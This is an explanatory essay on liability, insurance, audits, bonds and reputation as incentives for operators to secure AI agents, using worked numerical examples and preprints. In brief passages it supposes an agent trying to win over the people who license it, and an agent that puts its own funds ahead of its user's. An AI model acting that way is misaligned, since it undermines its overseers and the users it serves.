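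Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a supplier to lose $1,000,000, and a $50,000 protection would cut that chance to 2%. The protection prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the manufacturer's expected cost is $70,000 with the protection and $100,000 without it. Under negligence, if the court treats this protection as due care, the expected cost is $50,000 with it and $100,000 without it, so the manufacturer buys the protection under either rule.

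Under strict liability, a court only has to establish the harm and who caused it. For negligence, it also has to determine how much care was worthwhile and how much the operator took, and it can't require precautions that it can't observe. Shavell's example of such a precaution is how often a driver checks the mirror. With the purchasing agent, it might be whether the clerk who approves large payments actually reads them. If the manufacturer already meets the standard that the court can observe, it gains from making sure the clerk reads them only under strict liability.

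The rules also affect whether operators deploy the agent. Even with the protection, it causes $20,000 of expected harm a year. A strictly liable operator deploys it only if its work is worth more than $70,000, while an operator that avoids liability by taking due care deploys it if its work is worth more than $50,000. An agent worth $60,000 would therefore be deployed under negligence, although its total cost to society exceeds its value by $10,000.

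These results leave out the cost of the courts, as did the original comparison in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). That cost can be large. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) cites a survey of the American tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

Negligence may be especially hard to prove when an agent causes the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a claimant in the UK has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction. Foreseeability should become easier to show as particular failures become well known, and an operator can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable today. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that the complexity of AI can hide the facts a claimant needs to prove fault. It considers strict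 liability a viable alternative, since American law adopted it for defective products in the mid-twentieth century. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have had to show only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, not that anyone at OpenAI was careless.

### Dividing care among several firms

The victim can often prevent harm too. For example, a supplier could telephone the manufacturer whenever a payment is late and catch a diverted transfer in time. If the manufacturer compensates every loss in full, the supplier has no incentive to call. Courts can restore that incentive by denying compensation to careless victims, under a defence called contributory negligence. Shavell shows that both sides take the right amount of care under either strict liability with this defence or negligence, provided that the court sets the standards correctly.

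His analysis has one injurer and one victim, but the same reasoning applies to a provider, an operator and a tool supplier that could each help prevent a loss. Suppose the chance of a $1,000,000 loss is again 10%, and each of the three can spend $20,000 to lower it by 3 percentage points. All three should do so, because each precaution prevents $30,000 of expected harm.

| Rule | Who takes care | Expected harm | Care plus harm |
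|---|---|---|---|
| Operator strictly liable for everything | Operator | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Each strictly liable for a third | Nobody | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each liable only if negligent | All three | $10,000 | $70,000 |

Dividing liability into fixed shares works worst, because each firm would have to spend $20,000 on a precaution that saves it only $10,000. A negligence rule works because a careful firm owes nothing and the careless firms pay all the damages. A firm that skips the precaution faces at least $33,000 in expected liability, whatever the other two do. But this rule requires the court to know the right level of care for three different businesses.

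Contracts could produce the same result when only the operator is liable. The operator saves $30,000 from each of the other firms' precautions, so it could pay the provider and the tool supplier $20,000 each to take them. It would need proof that they had done so, and a small operator may have little influence over a large provider's training. The older idea of putting all liability on the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply, which Shavell traces to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, depends on one party's care being enough by itself, which it isn't in this example.

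*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds no established legal doctrine for failures of AI agents. It describes two proposals aimed at the companies that develop AI applications, product liability for defective design and unjust enrichment, under which a court takes away profits that a company made unfairly at others' expense.

Unjust enrichment may create only a weak incentive if a court can act only after harm occurs. A developer that skips the $50,000 protection saves that amount every year but causes harm in only one year out of ten. If the court took back one year's saving each time harm occurred, the developer would lose only $5,000 a year on average. The court would have to take $500,000 each time to make skipping unprofitable, so the remedy's effect depends on how much profit the court attributes to the missing protection.

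### When the operator can't pay

An operator can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses cases where the harm exceeds the injurer's assets.

In the first example, a solvent operator spends $50,000 on protection because it saves $80,000 in expected liability. An operator with assets of $200,000 loses $200,000 in a lawsuit whether the harm is $200,000 or $1,000,000. Protection saves it only $16,000 a year, so it doesn't buy it. Under strict liability, an operator needs assets of at least $625,000 for this protection to be worth buying. Under negligence, it needs $500,000, because due care removes its liability instead of just making a claim less likely.

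The small operator also deploys agents too readily. Its expected liability without protection is $20,000 a year, so it will run an agent worth $30,000 that causes $100,000 of expected harm.

Limited assets also distort an operator's choice between kinds of protection. A payment cap that halved the harm from a failure to $500,000 would be worth $50,000 a year to society, but nothing to an operator with $200,000 in assets, because it would lose everything either way. Such an operator has some reason to prevent failures but almost none to reduce the harm from each one, unless it can bring the loss below the value of its assets.

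The operator has no reason to insure voluntarily either. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $100,000 a year without protection, or $70,000 with protection, including what it spends on the protection itself. Most of that would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell finds that a risk-averse operator will insure only if its assets are above a critical level, and that a risk-neutral one won't insure at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), on insurance as a way to regulate frontier AI, reports strong evidence from environmental liability that limited assets weaken incentives in this way. It also finds that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

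An operator that mostly endangers its own customers is a partial exception. Customers who understand the risk will pay less for its service, which gives the operator a reason to protect them however few assets it has. A supplier awaiting payment, or a stranger whose systems the agent damages, cannot influence the operator in this way.

### Compulsory cover, provider liability and minimum standards

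Several policies could correct the small operator's incentives. The table shows how each would affect the operator with $200,000, assuming that premiums and fees equal the payouts they cover. Ideally, the operator would buy the protection and deploy only agents worth more than $70,000 a year.

| Policy | Does it buy protection? | It deploys agents worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | No | $20,000 |
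| Compulsory full cover, insurer can verify protection | Yes | $70,000 |
| Compulsory full cover, insurer can't verify | No | $100,000 |
| Provider pays what the operator can't, and can verify | Yes | $70,000 |
| Provider pays what the operator can't, but can't verify | No | $100,000 |
| Minimum standard plus strict liability | Yes | $54,000 |
| Minimum assets of $625,000 | Not allowed to operate | – |

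Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can check whether an operator has the protection and charge $20,000 with it and $100,000 without. If the insurer can't check, compulsory insurance can make things worse. An uninsured operator with $700,000 would buy the protection because it saves $56,000. If the law makes the operator buy $500,000 of cover, only $500,000 of its own money is at risk. The protection then saves it $40,000, which is less than the protection costs, so the operator stops buying it. The premium itself can have a similar effect. In Shavell's example, a party with $200,000 that faces a $1,000,000 claim and pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose, and therefore less reason to be careful.

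Requiring insurance can also exclude useful businesses that can't afford the premium, so Shavell concludes that the best requirement may be cover for less than the full harm. He adds that this exclusion matters less for firms that can borrow against their future profits, and that full cover is desirable for them if insurers can observe care. A minimum-assets rule excludes more firms because they must hold enough to pay for the actual harm, even when they might comfortably be able to pay the expected harm.

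If the provider must pay the remaining $800,000, it would expect to pay $80,000 a year for an unprotected operator and $16,000 for a protected one, so it could offer a discount of up to $64,000 for verified protection. The operator would accept any discount above $34,000. A provider can observe how its model behaves, but it may not know what permissions an operator has granted or whether a clerk checks payments. If it can't tell which operators are protected, it has to charge them all the same, and careful operators subsidize careless ones. Shavell also notes research suggesting that firms facing liability for others may hold less capital to limit what they can lose.

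An enforced minimum standard works regardless of the operator's assets. But it gives the operator too little reason to limit deployment, because an operator that complies doesn't pay for all the harm that remains. The regulator also needs to know what protection is worthwhile for every operator, not just the few that end up in court. Suppose the $50,000 protection would cost half of all operators $90,000 because they run older systems. Those operators shouldn't buy it, and solvent ones wouldn't under strict liability, but a uniform standard would force them to. Laufer and colleagues found that a standard for operators alone can also lead a provider to do less.

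*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and administrative cost. Escaping lawsuits could matter a lot for AI agents, because a victim may never learn whose agent caused the harm. In the example, even a solvent operator stops buying protection once the chance of having to pay for harm falls below 62.5%.

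Liability and regulation each have gaps that the other can partly fill. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. For AI agents, a standard could require precautions that are cheap for nearly everyone and easy to inspect, such as payment limits and a way to cut off access. Liability could then encourage further precautions that depend on the operator's circumstances.

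### When insurance improves security

Voluntary insurance for operators poses the same verification problem. *Economic Incentives to Increase Security in the Internet* (2009), by Marc Lelarge and Jean Bolot, models a network in which each user's protection also benefits others. Insurance leads more users to protect themselves if insurers can observe protection and charge unprotected users more. If insurers can't observe it, insurance weakens users' incentive to protect themselves, which economists call moral hazard.

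An insurer that covers many connected firms may correct an externality. In the first payoff table, two firms each lose $40,000 because neither will pay $30,000 for protection. A single insurer can offer both firms full cover for slightly less than $10,000 each, on condition that they buy protection. Each firm then pays just under $40,000 in total, and the insurer keeps nearly $20,000 because there are no claims.

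Neither firm gains by refusing. If B refused, the insurer would no longer require A to protect, since $30,000 of protection would save only $20,000 of A's losses, and B would again lose $40,000. *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2018), by Mohammad Mahdi Khalili, Parinaz Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu, finds this kind of profit opportunity in a model with one insurer that screens its clients' security before setting terms. The insurer in effect sells each client a commitment that the others will protect themselves. The paper identifies conditions under which this both improves security across the network and raises the insurer's profit.

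Competition among insurers can remove this opportunity. If different insurers cover A and B, A's insurer saves only $20,000 in claims when A protects, so it can't offer a discount that covers the $30,000 cost. Both firms stay unprotected unless each has to compensate the other, which would give each insurer a reason to require protection.

Verification is harder for an agent than for a sprinkler system because an operator can widen the agent's permissions the day after an inspection. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An insurer can still check permissions automatically, or refuse claims if the operator has removed a payment limit, without interpreting every decision.

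*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes using records of an agent's behaviour, along with where it is deployed and what its customers could lose, to estimate the losses that an insurance contract depends on. An insurer could use such records to see, before any claim arises, how often an agent tries to exceed its limits, but they are less informative about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

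### Losses that strike many clients at once

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 2% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so it expects $20 million in claims. If the losses are independent, claims will almost never exceed $40 million. If every client uses the same model and a single flaw would expose them all, there is a 2% chance of $1 billion in claims and a 98% chance of none.

The expected claims are the same, but the insurer now needs about $980 million of extra capital to be sure of paying. If holding that capital costs 8% a year, it adds roughly $78,000 to each client's $20,000 premium. Many operators would decline cover at that price. The insurer could cap its total payout or exclude failures of the shared model, but then operators would lack cover for the event they can't handle alone.

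An insurer might also sell the cover without enough capital. It would have the same incentive as the operator with $200,000, because it can't lose more than it owns. It could charge little more than $20,000, collect premiums in 49 years out of 50 and go bankrupt in the other. If clients choose by price and can't judge an insurer's reserves, it will take business from more cautious insurers. Rules on insurers' capital therefore matter as much as rules on operators if insurance is to pay for large failures.

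Shared risk can still encourage some useful precautions. An insurer worried about a flaw shared by many clients has reason to give larger discounts for protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as human approval of large payments. It might also charge less to operators that use a less popular model, so that a single flaw would affect fewer of its clients.

### A simulated market

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates a market with 5,000 defenders, 50 ransomware attackers and 200 insurers. It bases its numbers on published data about ransomware and large companies. In each round, a defender invests in security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever it expects to be cheapest. Attackers then choose targets at random and attack if they expect a profit and can afford the attempt. Investment raises the chance of stopping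 an attack, with diminishing returns, and its effect wears off without further spending.

| Policy | What happens to defenders |
|---|---|
| No intervention | They lose everything, largely to ransoms and recovery costs |
| Minimum investment of 1% of wealth per round | They lose everything, mostly to security spending |
| Minimum investment of 2% | They keep a sizeable share, and attacks stop |
| Compulsory insurance | They lose everything, and insurers end about 10% richer |
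| Insurance sold without profit | More of them insure, but they still lose everything |

Defenders also spend less on security in total with the 2% minimum than with the 1% minimum. The 2% minimum raises average protection above 70% within about ten rounds, before attackers can build up money from easy targets. With the 1% minimum, attackers survive by robbing small, weakly protected firms, and defenders have to keep spending for hundreds of rounds. Minimums above 2% also stop the attacks but waste money.

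Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that security is a weakest-link game. In their account, weak defenders harm strong ones by financing the attackers, whereas in Varian's one operator's weakness immediately exposes everyone. If they are right, a minimum standard would do less against attackers, such as state agencies, that have other sources of money.

The 2% figure isn't a recommendation a regulator could adopt. The simulation sets defenders' wealth from data on annual revenue but gives them no further income in the main runs, so security spending alone can ruin them. When their wealth grows by at least 1% a round, it grows faster than ransoms reduce it, even though their protection falls to zero. The model also leaves out insurance exclusions, breaches that spread between firms, and losses that hit many clients at once.

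The simulation's pessimistic result on insurance has a more specific cause. Insurers charge better-protected clients less, but defenders ignore this when they decide how much to invest in security. When insurance is compulsory, they buy the policy first and then consider investing further. The simulation therefore shows that spreading losses doesn't stop attacks, but it doesn't test whether lower premiums for verified protection would lead defenders to invest more, which is the main way insurance could improve security.

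### Law and insurance in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. Courts can consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective. They can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules give providers and tool suppliers a reason to secure what they sell and keep issuing security updates.

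The incentive is strongest for consumer products. Only individuals can claim, not companies. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or damage to property used only for work. A supplier that lost money to the manufacturer's purchasing agent would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The directive also does little to change the behaviour of operators that only use an agent, since it targets those who make or substantially modify products.

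The EU's AI Act creates a different incentive by requiring high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs make it easier for victims to prove negligence and for insurers to verify protection, though they don't stop a breach by themselves. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

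Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion makes a solvent operator bear its own losses, so it should take more care, but if the operator has few assets, more of the loss falls on its victims. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover an agent's failures by default, which insurers call silent cover. Silent cover gives operators the weakest incentive to take care, because the premium doesn't depend on how they protect their agents.

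Other insurers are selling dedicated products. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites new AI liability policies from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, and suggests that harm from an agent drifting beyond its instructions may need separate clauses in existing policies. It warns that insurance could create moral hazard unless liability depends on checks such as whether the operator verified the agent's constraints. An insurer selling a dedicated policy can base the premium on the agents' permissions and payment limits. If the premium depends only on how many agents a firm runs, the firm has an incentive to run fewer agents but not to make any of them safer.

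Some providers also promise to cover certain customers' legal losses, as Microsoft has for its generative AI products. Such a promise gives the provider a reason to improve its model and the customer a reason to be less careful. As with insurance, the provider can limit this carelessness by making the promise conditional on safeguards it can check.

### The case against new duties

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues in comments to NIST, the American standards agency, that new legal duties could reduce security if operators can't tell what the law allows. Detecting a hijacked agent requires detailed logs, but those logs often contain personal data. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to process insurance claims may need records of the agent's actions to spot prompt injection, and those records may include protected health information.

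American regulators have penalised firms both for too little oversight and for keeping too much data. ICLE contrasts the Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for using surveillance technology without reasonable safeguards, with its order that the delivery company Drizly delete data it no longer needed. A firm that can't predict whether regulators will fault it for monitoring too little or for keeping too much data may put off monitoring altogether.

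In the first example, suppose the $50,000 protection is monitoring, and the operator sees a 5% chance of a $700,000 penalty for keeping too much data. The expected penalty of $35,000 raises the cost of monitoring to $85,000. Even a solvent operator then gives it up, because the monitoring saves it only $80,000. ICLE expects smaller operators to be affected most, because large companies can spread legal costs over more business.

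The evidence for the size of this effect is mostly indirect. ICLE cites research finding that Europe's data protection law led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store, and that greater uncertainty roughly halves firms' first-year investment response to changes in demand. Neither result measures security monitoring. ICLE also invokes Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling to argue that even modest legal ambiguity can eliminate much useful monitoring, but that ceiling limits how much firms should spend and doesn't show how sharply they cut monitoring when its cost rises. ICLE also reports that European incident-reporting rules are associated with better detection and response, which supports mandates.

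ICLE wants NIST to define which logs are needed for security, how long firms may keep them and who may see them, with separate guidance for fields such as health care and finance. It prefers such definitions to prescriptive mandates. It also asks for a common format for incident reports, so that firms don't have to prepare a different report for each regulator.

This is a good argument for clear rules but only a limited one against duties. A regulation that required specific logs and protected firms that kept them would also remove the $35,000 expected penalty. A vague duty to take "reasonable" care would leave it in place, as would a negligence rule until courts had decided enough cases to show what it required. Published definitions could help in both situations by giving courts a standard of due care and insurers a list of protections to check before offering a discount.

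## Audits, bonds and reputation

An insurer can check an operator's protections before offering a discount, but most customers can't, so they may refuse to pay extra for an agent that its operator describes as secure. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars, and Ross Anderson later applied it to security products.

Suppose several firms run purchasing agents for clients. An agent's work is worth $110,000 a year to a client, but a failure costs the client $500,000. With basic security, the chance of a failure is 10% a year, so the agent is worth $60,000 after expected losses. Extra protection cuts the chance to 2% and makes the agent worth $100,000. Running an agent costs $50,000 with basic security and $85,000 with extra protection.

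If clients could recognise the protected agents, they would pay up to $100,000 for one, and a careful operator could earn $15,000 per client. If they can't, and half of all agents are protected, they will pay at most $80,000 for any agent. Careful operators then lose $5,000 per client, while careless ones earn $30,000. The careful operators leave the market or drop the protection, and the price falls to $60,000. Clients are left without protection that costs $35,000 and would have prevented $40,000 of losses.

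### When a certificate helps

A certificate that clients trust would raise the price of an agent by $40,000. To separate careful operators from careless ones, it must cost careless operators more than $40,000 and careful operators less than $5,000. At a higher cost, careful operators would do better by dropping the protection and selling without a certificate, which would earn them $10,000.

Suppose the test costs $4,000 per attempt, careful operators always pass, and a certificate earns a careless operator $40,000 for as long as clients believe in it. A careless operator that passes with probability s needs 1/s attempts on average, so it expects to pay $4,000/s. That exceeds $40,000, and deters the operator, only if s is below 10%. If s is 50%, the expected cost is $8,000 and applying is profitable. Well-known careful operators might not apply, because clients already trust them, and the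 certified agents could then be less secure than the rest.

Edelman found this pattern among websites that displayed trust seals in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications* (2009). His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* gives figures from a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman sat. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. He contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements.

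TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither figure measures how safe the certified sites were. TRUSTe could have argued more persuasively that its standards covered privacy, so a site might meet them and still be unsafe in other ways. But a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of safety would have been misled. Clients could make the same mistake by assuming that an agent's certificate for data storage also covered prompt injection.

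Edelman (2006) attributes lenient certification partly to how issuers are paid, since many earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant. Charging the same fee whether an applicant passes or fails would reduce this bias, although a strict issuer could still lose applicants to a lenient one. An insurer that pays when a certified operator fails has a better reason to be strict.

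### How large a penalty has to be

A certificate also has to remain accurate after the test. A certified operator that has promised to keep the $35,000 protection will do so if the penalty for dropping it, multiplied by the probability of being caught, is at least $35,000. If an auditor checks one operator in ten each year and never makes a mistake, the penalty has to be at least $350,000.

Real audits make two kinds of error. Let a be the chance of an audit, d the chance that it detects missing protection, and e the chance that it wrongly fails a compliant operator. The operator risks a penalty F either way, so only the difference between the two risks encourages it to comply. For a protection that costs k, the condition becomes

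a(d − e)F ≥ k.

The last column below assumes that audits catch 80% of violations and wrongly fail 5% of compliant operators.

| Chance of an audit each year | Smallest penalty, perfect audits | Smallest penalty, audits with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $350,000 | $466,700 |
| 25% | $140,000 | $186,700 |
| 50% | $70,000 | $93,300 |
| 100% | $35,000 | $46,700 |

Rare audits with heavy penalties are the cheapest to run, but they only work on operators that can pay the penalties. The auditor must audit an operator with $200,000 in at least 23% of years. If the operator has less than $46,700, even an audit every year isn't enough.

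At the smallest penalty that deters violations, a compliant operator expects to lose $2,333 a year to mistaken penalties, however often audits happen. Confirming each failure with a second, independent audit would reduce this loss to $137. It would also let more violators escape, so with a 10% chance of an audit, the penalty would have to rise to $549,000. If an audit is no more likely to fail a violator than a compliant operator, no penalty will deter violations.

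### Paying the penalty in advance

A bond is a deposit that an operator hands over before its agent starts work and forfeits after a verified failure. The operator can't escape the penalty by running out of money. Nobody has to inspect the operator's security measures, because forfeiture depends only on whether the agent failed.

In the example, the extra protection lowers the chance of a failure by 8 percentage points. The bond therefore has to be at least $437,500 to make the $35,000 protection worth buying. If clients could prove only half of all failures and trace them to the operator, the bond would have to be at least $875,000.

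A careful operator still has a 2% chance of forfeiting the bond each year, an expected cost of $8,750. If the money goes to the client, the client should be willing to pay that much more for the service. Locking up the capital is a bigger problem because, at 5% a year, it costs $21,875, more than the $15,000 a careful operator earns. If the deposit pays 4% interest, the net cost falls to $4,375 and the operator keeps $10,625, slightly more than it would earn with neither the bond nor the protection.

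### Reputation and the option to start again

A good reputation can work like a bond that requires no deposit, since an operator that cheats its clients loses future business. But operators can often replace an agent's identity cheaply. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a theoretical preprint, examines when reputation is enough to keep an agent honest if whoever controls it can start again under a new name.

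In this model, an agent's business depends on its average rating and on how much evidence supports that rating. In each period, the controller can either run the agent honestly for a fee or steal part of the money clients have entrusted to it. After stealing, the controller pays a restart cost and begins again with a poor reputation.

The example below uses the paper's baseline values, with dollars and years added as units. The fee is 6% of the money the agent handles in a year, and an agent that cheats can keep 70% of that money. Restarting costs $5,000, and a new identity handles only $1,000 a year. The figures below come from the paper's formula for the limiting case in which reputation doesn't change during honest work.

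| Money handled each year | Value today of a dollar next year | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0.90 | $12,000 | $9,540 |
| $100,000 | $0.90 | $60,000 | $65,540 |
| $20,000 | $0.95 | $24,000 | $10,140 |
| $100,000 | $0.95 | $120,000 | $66,140 |

A controller that values next year's dollar at 90 cents cheats once the agent handles more than about $44,600. Each extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to the gain from cheating but only 60 cents to the present value of honest fees, even if those fees continue forever. A better reputation brings more business, so it makes cheating more tempting. If the controller values next year's dollar at 95 cents, the same fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation strengthens the incentive to stay honest. A marketplace that gives more business to agents with good records could therefore increase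 the temptation for impatient controllers.

The formula is least reliable where new identities recover quickly, because it describes a limiting case in which an agent that restarts under a new identity never rebuilds its business. Gatta and colleagues solve the full model numerically and find that the formula is accurate when reputation changes very slowly, but less accurate as reputation responds faster to recent behaviour.

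They also find that cheating is more attractive when the agent keeps its old name and part of its record than when it has to start from nothing. The proof holds the value of future business fixed, but their simulations generally show the same pattern. Easily obtained new identities do the most damage when a new agent can win business quickly. A marketplace could limit how much money a new agent may handle and erase an agent's good record after a proven theft.

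### When a larger deposit weakens discipline

Gatta and colleagues then add a deposit proportional to the money the agent handles. The controller loses the deposit if it cheats, but even an honest controller has to keep it locked up for as long as the agent operates. The next table covers the agent that handles $100,000 and a controller that values a dollar next year at 95 cents today.

| Deposit | Yearly cost of locked capital | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Advantage of honesty |
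|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $120,000 | $66,140 | $53,860 |
| $50,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $15,950 | $84,050 |
| $50,000 | 5.5% | $65,000 | $15,620 | $49,380 |

In the last row, the deposit has reduced the advantage of honesty. A cheat loses each dollar of deposit once. An honest controller pays 5.5 cents a year for it forever, which is worth $1.10 today. In general, if a is the yearly cost of locking up a dollar and β is the value today of a dollar next year, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat when

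a > 1 − β

and the agent handles enough money. At exactly a = 1 − β, an honest controller loses as much from having the deposit locked up forever as a cheat loses by forfeiting it.

The controller in the last row still stays honest. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, a larger deposit never makes an honest agent cheat if the yearly cost of capital is below the fee rate and the deposit is smaller than the amount a cheat could steal. A larger deposit increases the temptation to cheat only where honesty was already the better choice.

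They don't address what happens outside those limits. Suppose capital costs 12% a year and the deposit is $60,000. Locking up the deposit costs $7,200 a year, more than the $6,000 fee, so honest work loses money. Stealing $70,000 would leave the controller $5,000 ahead after it forfeited the deposit and paid the restart cost, so it would rather cheat than close the business and take its deposit back.

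A marketplace can avoid much of this problem by paying interest on deposits. Gatta and colleagues also suggest using assets that have few other uses, because they cost less to lock up. But an asset that is hard to sell or use may also be less painful to lose.

A smaller deposit may be enough when the controller also has a reputation to protect. In the $100,000 example, with a 5.5% cost of capital, a deposit of about $62,400 makes cheating unprofitable even for a controller that ignores the future. A controller that values next year's dollar at 90 cents needs a deposit of only about $12,200, because it also stands to lose its future fees.

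In the model, a larger deposit also reduces the effort that controllers of always-honest agents put into quality, because it makes extra business less profitable. If quality includes security, a deposit meant to prevent theft by the controller could make the agent easier for others to hijack. The threat of losing a reputation or deposit also doesn't deter a hijacker, because both belong to somebody else.

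### Permissions tied to tests

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026), a preprint, proposes limiting what an agent may do until it has passed adversarial tests, whereas deposits punish an operator after something goes wrong. Three scores measure how well the agent keeps to its instructions, resists fabricated information and responds to pressure in ethical dilemmas. The lowest score determines its permissions, so an agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55 has the same permissions as one that scores 0.55 on all three.

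Certified scores decline over time, so an agent must be retested to keep its permissions. If scores fall by about 10% a month and the current level requires 0.5, an agent with a score of 0.55 drops a level within a month. Agents also face random audits, and any change to an agent's architecture or weights cancels its certificate. An agent that delegates a task is liable for the agent it chooses, which must itself hold the necessary certificate.

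Baxi claims three results. The first is that an agent's weakest score limits its financial exposure. This follows almost directly from the rules, which cap the total contract penalties an agent can face at each level. The cap doesn't limit harm to outsiders. An agent with $10,000 of possible contract penalties could still do $1,000,000 of damage to a stranger's systems.

The second is that agents earn more by becoming more robust than by becoming more capable. In the model, capability has no effect on income and robustness costs nothing to acquire. But if an operator needed the $35,000 protection to reach the next level of permissions, and that level would bring in only another $30,000 a year, the operator wouldn't buy the protection. Baxi acknowledges that the incentive also weakens if there is little demand for highly certified agents or too many of them.

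The third result, that average safety never falls as the economy grows, is wrong as stated. Baxi measures safety as average robustness, weighted by exposure. Suppose the only agent has robustness 0.9 and exposure $100,000. If a second agent enters with robustness 0.5 and exposure $20,000, the average falls to 0.83. The proof shows that a new agent adds to the weighted total, which isn't enough to keep the average from falling.

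The design also depends on its tests predicting how agents behave in real work. Baxi requires at least three different AI models to score each audit and limits the system to tasks whose results a machine can check. Nobody has yet tried the whole design, even in simulation. An operator might also give an agent that has passed all three tests much wider access than its task requires.

### A bond with a safe harbour

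*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), also a theoretical preprint, combines permission to operate with a bond. People affected by an agent contribute a special currency to support or oppose running it for a set period. The mechanism adds the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the total, so five supporters who give 4 units each count for 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units counts for 36. If support is high enough, the operator receives a licence for a limited amount of computing power, and the hardware enforces the limit.

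The operator also posts a bond, which it forfeits if the agent causes verified harm. In return, a safe harbour limits the operator's liability to the bond while the agent stays within the authorised conditions. Outside those conditions, its liability is unlimited.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, contributors put their money on the side they favour and have no reason to delay, and that broad support can defeat a wealthy opponent. It doesn't prove that operators take enough care.

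The size of the bond determines whether they do. Under a safe harbour with a $200,000 bond, even a solvent operator would have the same weak incentive as an operator with only $200,000 in assets, and would drop the $35,000 protection. To prevent this, the bond would again have to be at least $437,500, unless the authorised conditions required the protection and the hardware could confirm that it was in place.

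Hardware can confirm which model ran, how much computing power it used and whether it stayed within approved tools, but it can't establish that a payment harmed somebody. Chandra and colleagues leave that judgment to a trusted verifier, whose findings people can challenge and appeal. They limit the design to agents whose harm is reversible and whose results are easy to check, such as one that manages a shared treasury.

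Only harmed people who contributed against the agent receive money from the bond. A supplier that hadn't contributed against the agent would get nothing if its payment were diverted. The size of the contribution doesn't affect the compensation, so anyone worried about an agent might make a token contribution against it as insurance. The agent could also try to win over the people who decide whether it may run, a problem the paper leaves open.

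| | Permissions tied to tests | Bond with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | Limits permissions before harm occurs | Charges the operator after harm occurs |
| What someone has to verify | Whether test scores predict behaviour | Whether harm occurred and who suffered it |
| What the paper proves | Contract penalties stay below a cap | How affected people contribute |
| What remains unproven | That protection is worth its cost to the operator | That the operator buys enough protection |

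The two safeguards could work together. Tests could keep a poorly protected agent away from large payments, while a bond would give the agent's operator a reason to prevent failures the tests missed.

### Punishing the agent or its operator

These papers use the word "agent" for different decision-makers. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the agent is in effect whoever controls the software and keeps the stolen money. Baxi describes agents that maximise their own profit. Chandra and colleagues give the agent no money and make the operator post the bond.

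Fining an AI agent may achieve little. Kolt cites the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that robots don't necessarily care about money because they pursue whatever goal their designers gave them. Designers could make an agent value its own funds, but it would then have a reason to put its own interests ahead of its user's. Kolt adds that agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation, and a fine won't help an agent recognise a planted instruction.

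If the operator has to pay, a fine can still give it a reason to test the agent, narrow its permissions or replace it. But the operator can keep the agent's account nearly empty if the penalty reaches only that account. With $5,000 in the account and a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for skipping the $35,000 protection is $500. The operator can also abandon the account and register a new agent.

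Unlike penalties, limits on permissions should apply to the agent directly. A payment cap works whether an agent is hijacked, mistaken or indifferent to money, as long as the agent can't get around it. But an operator running ten agents with a $5,000 cap each can still put $50,000 at risk. A marketplace therefore needs to know which agents belong to the same operator so that it can collect penalties and set an overall limit.
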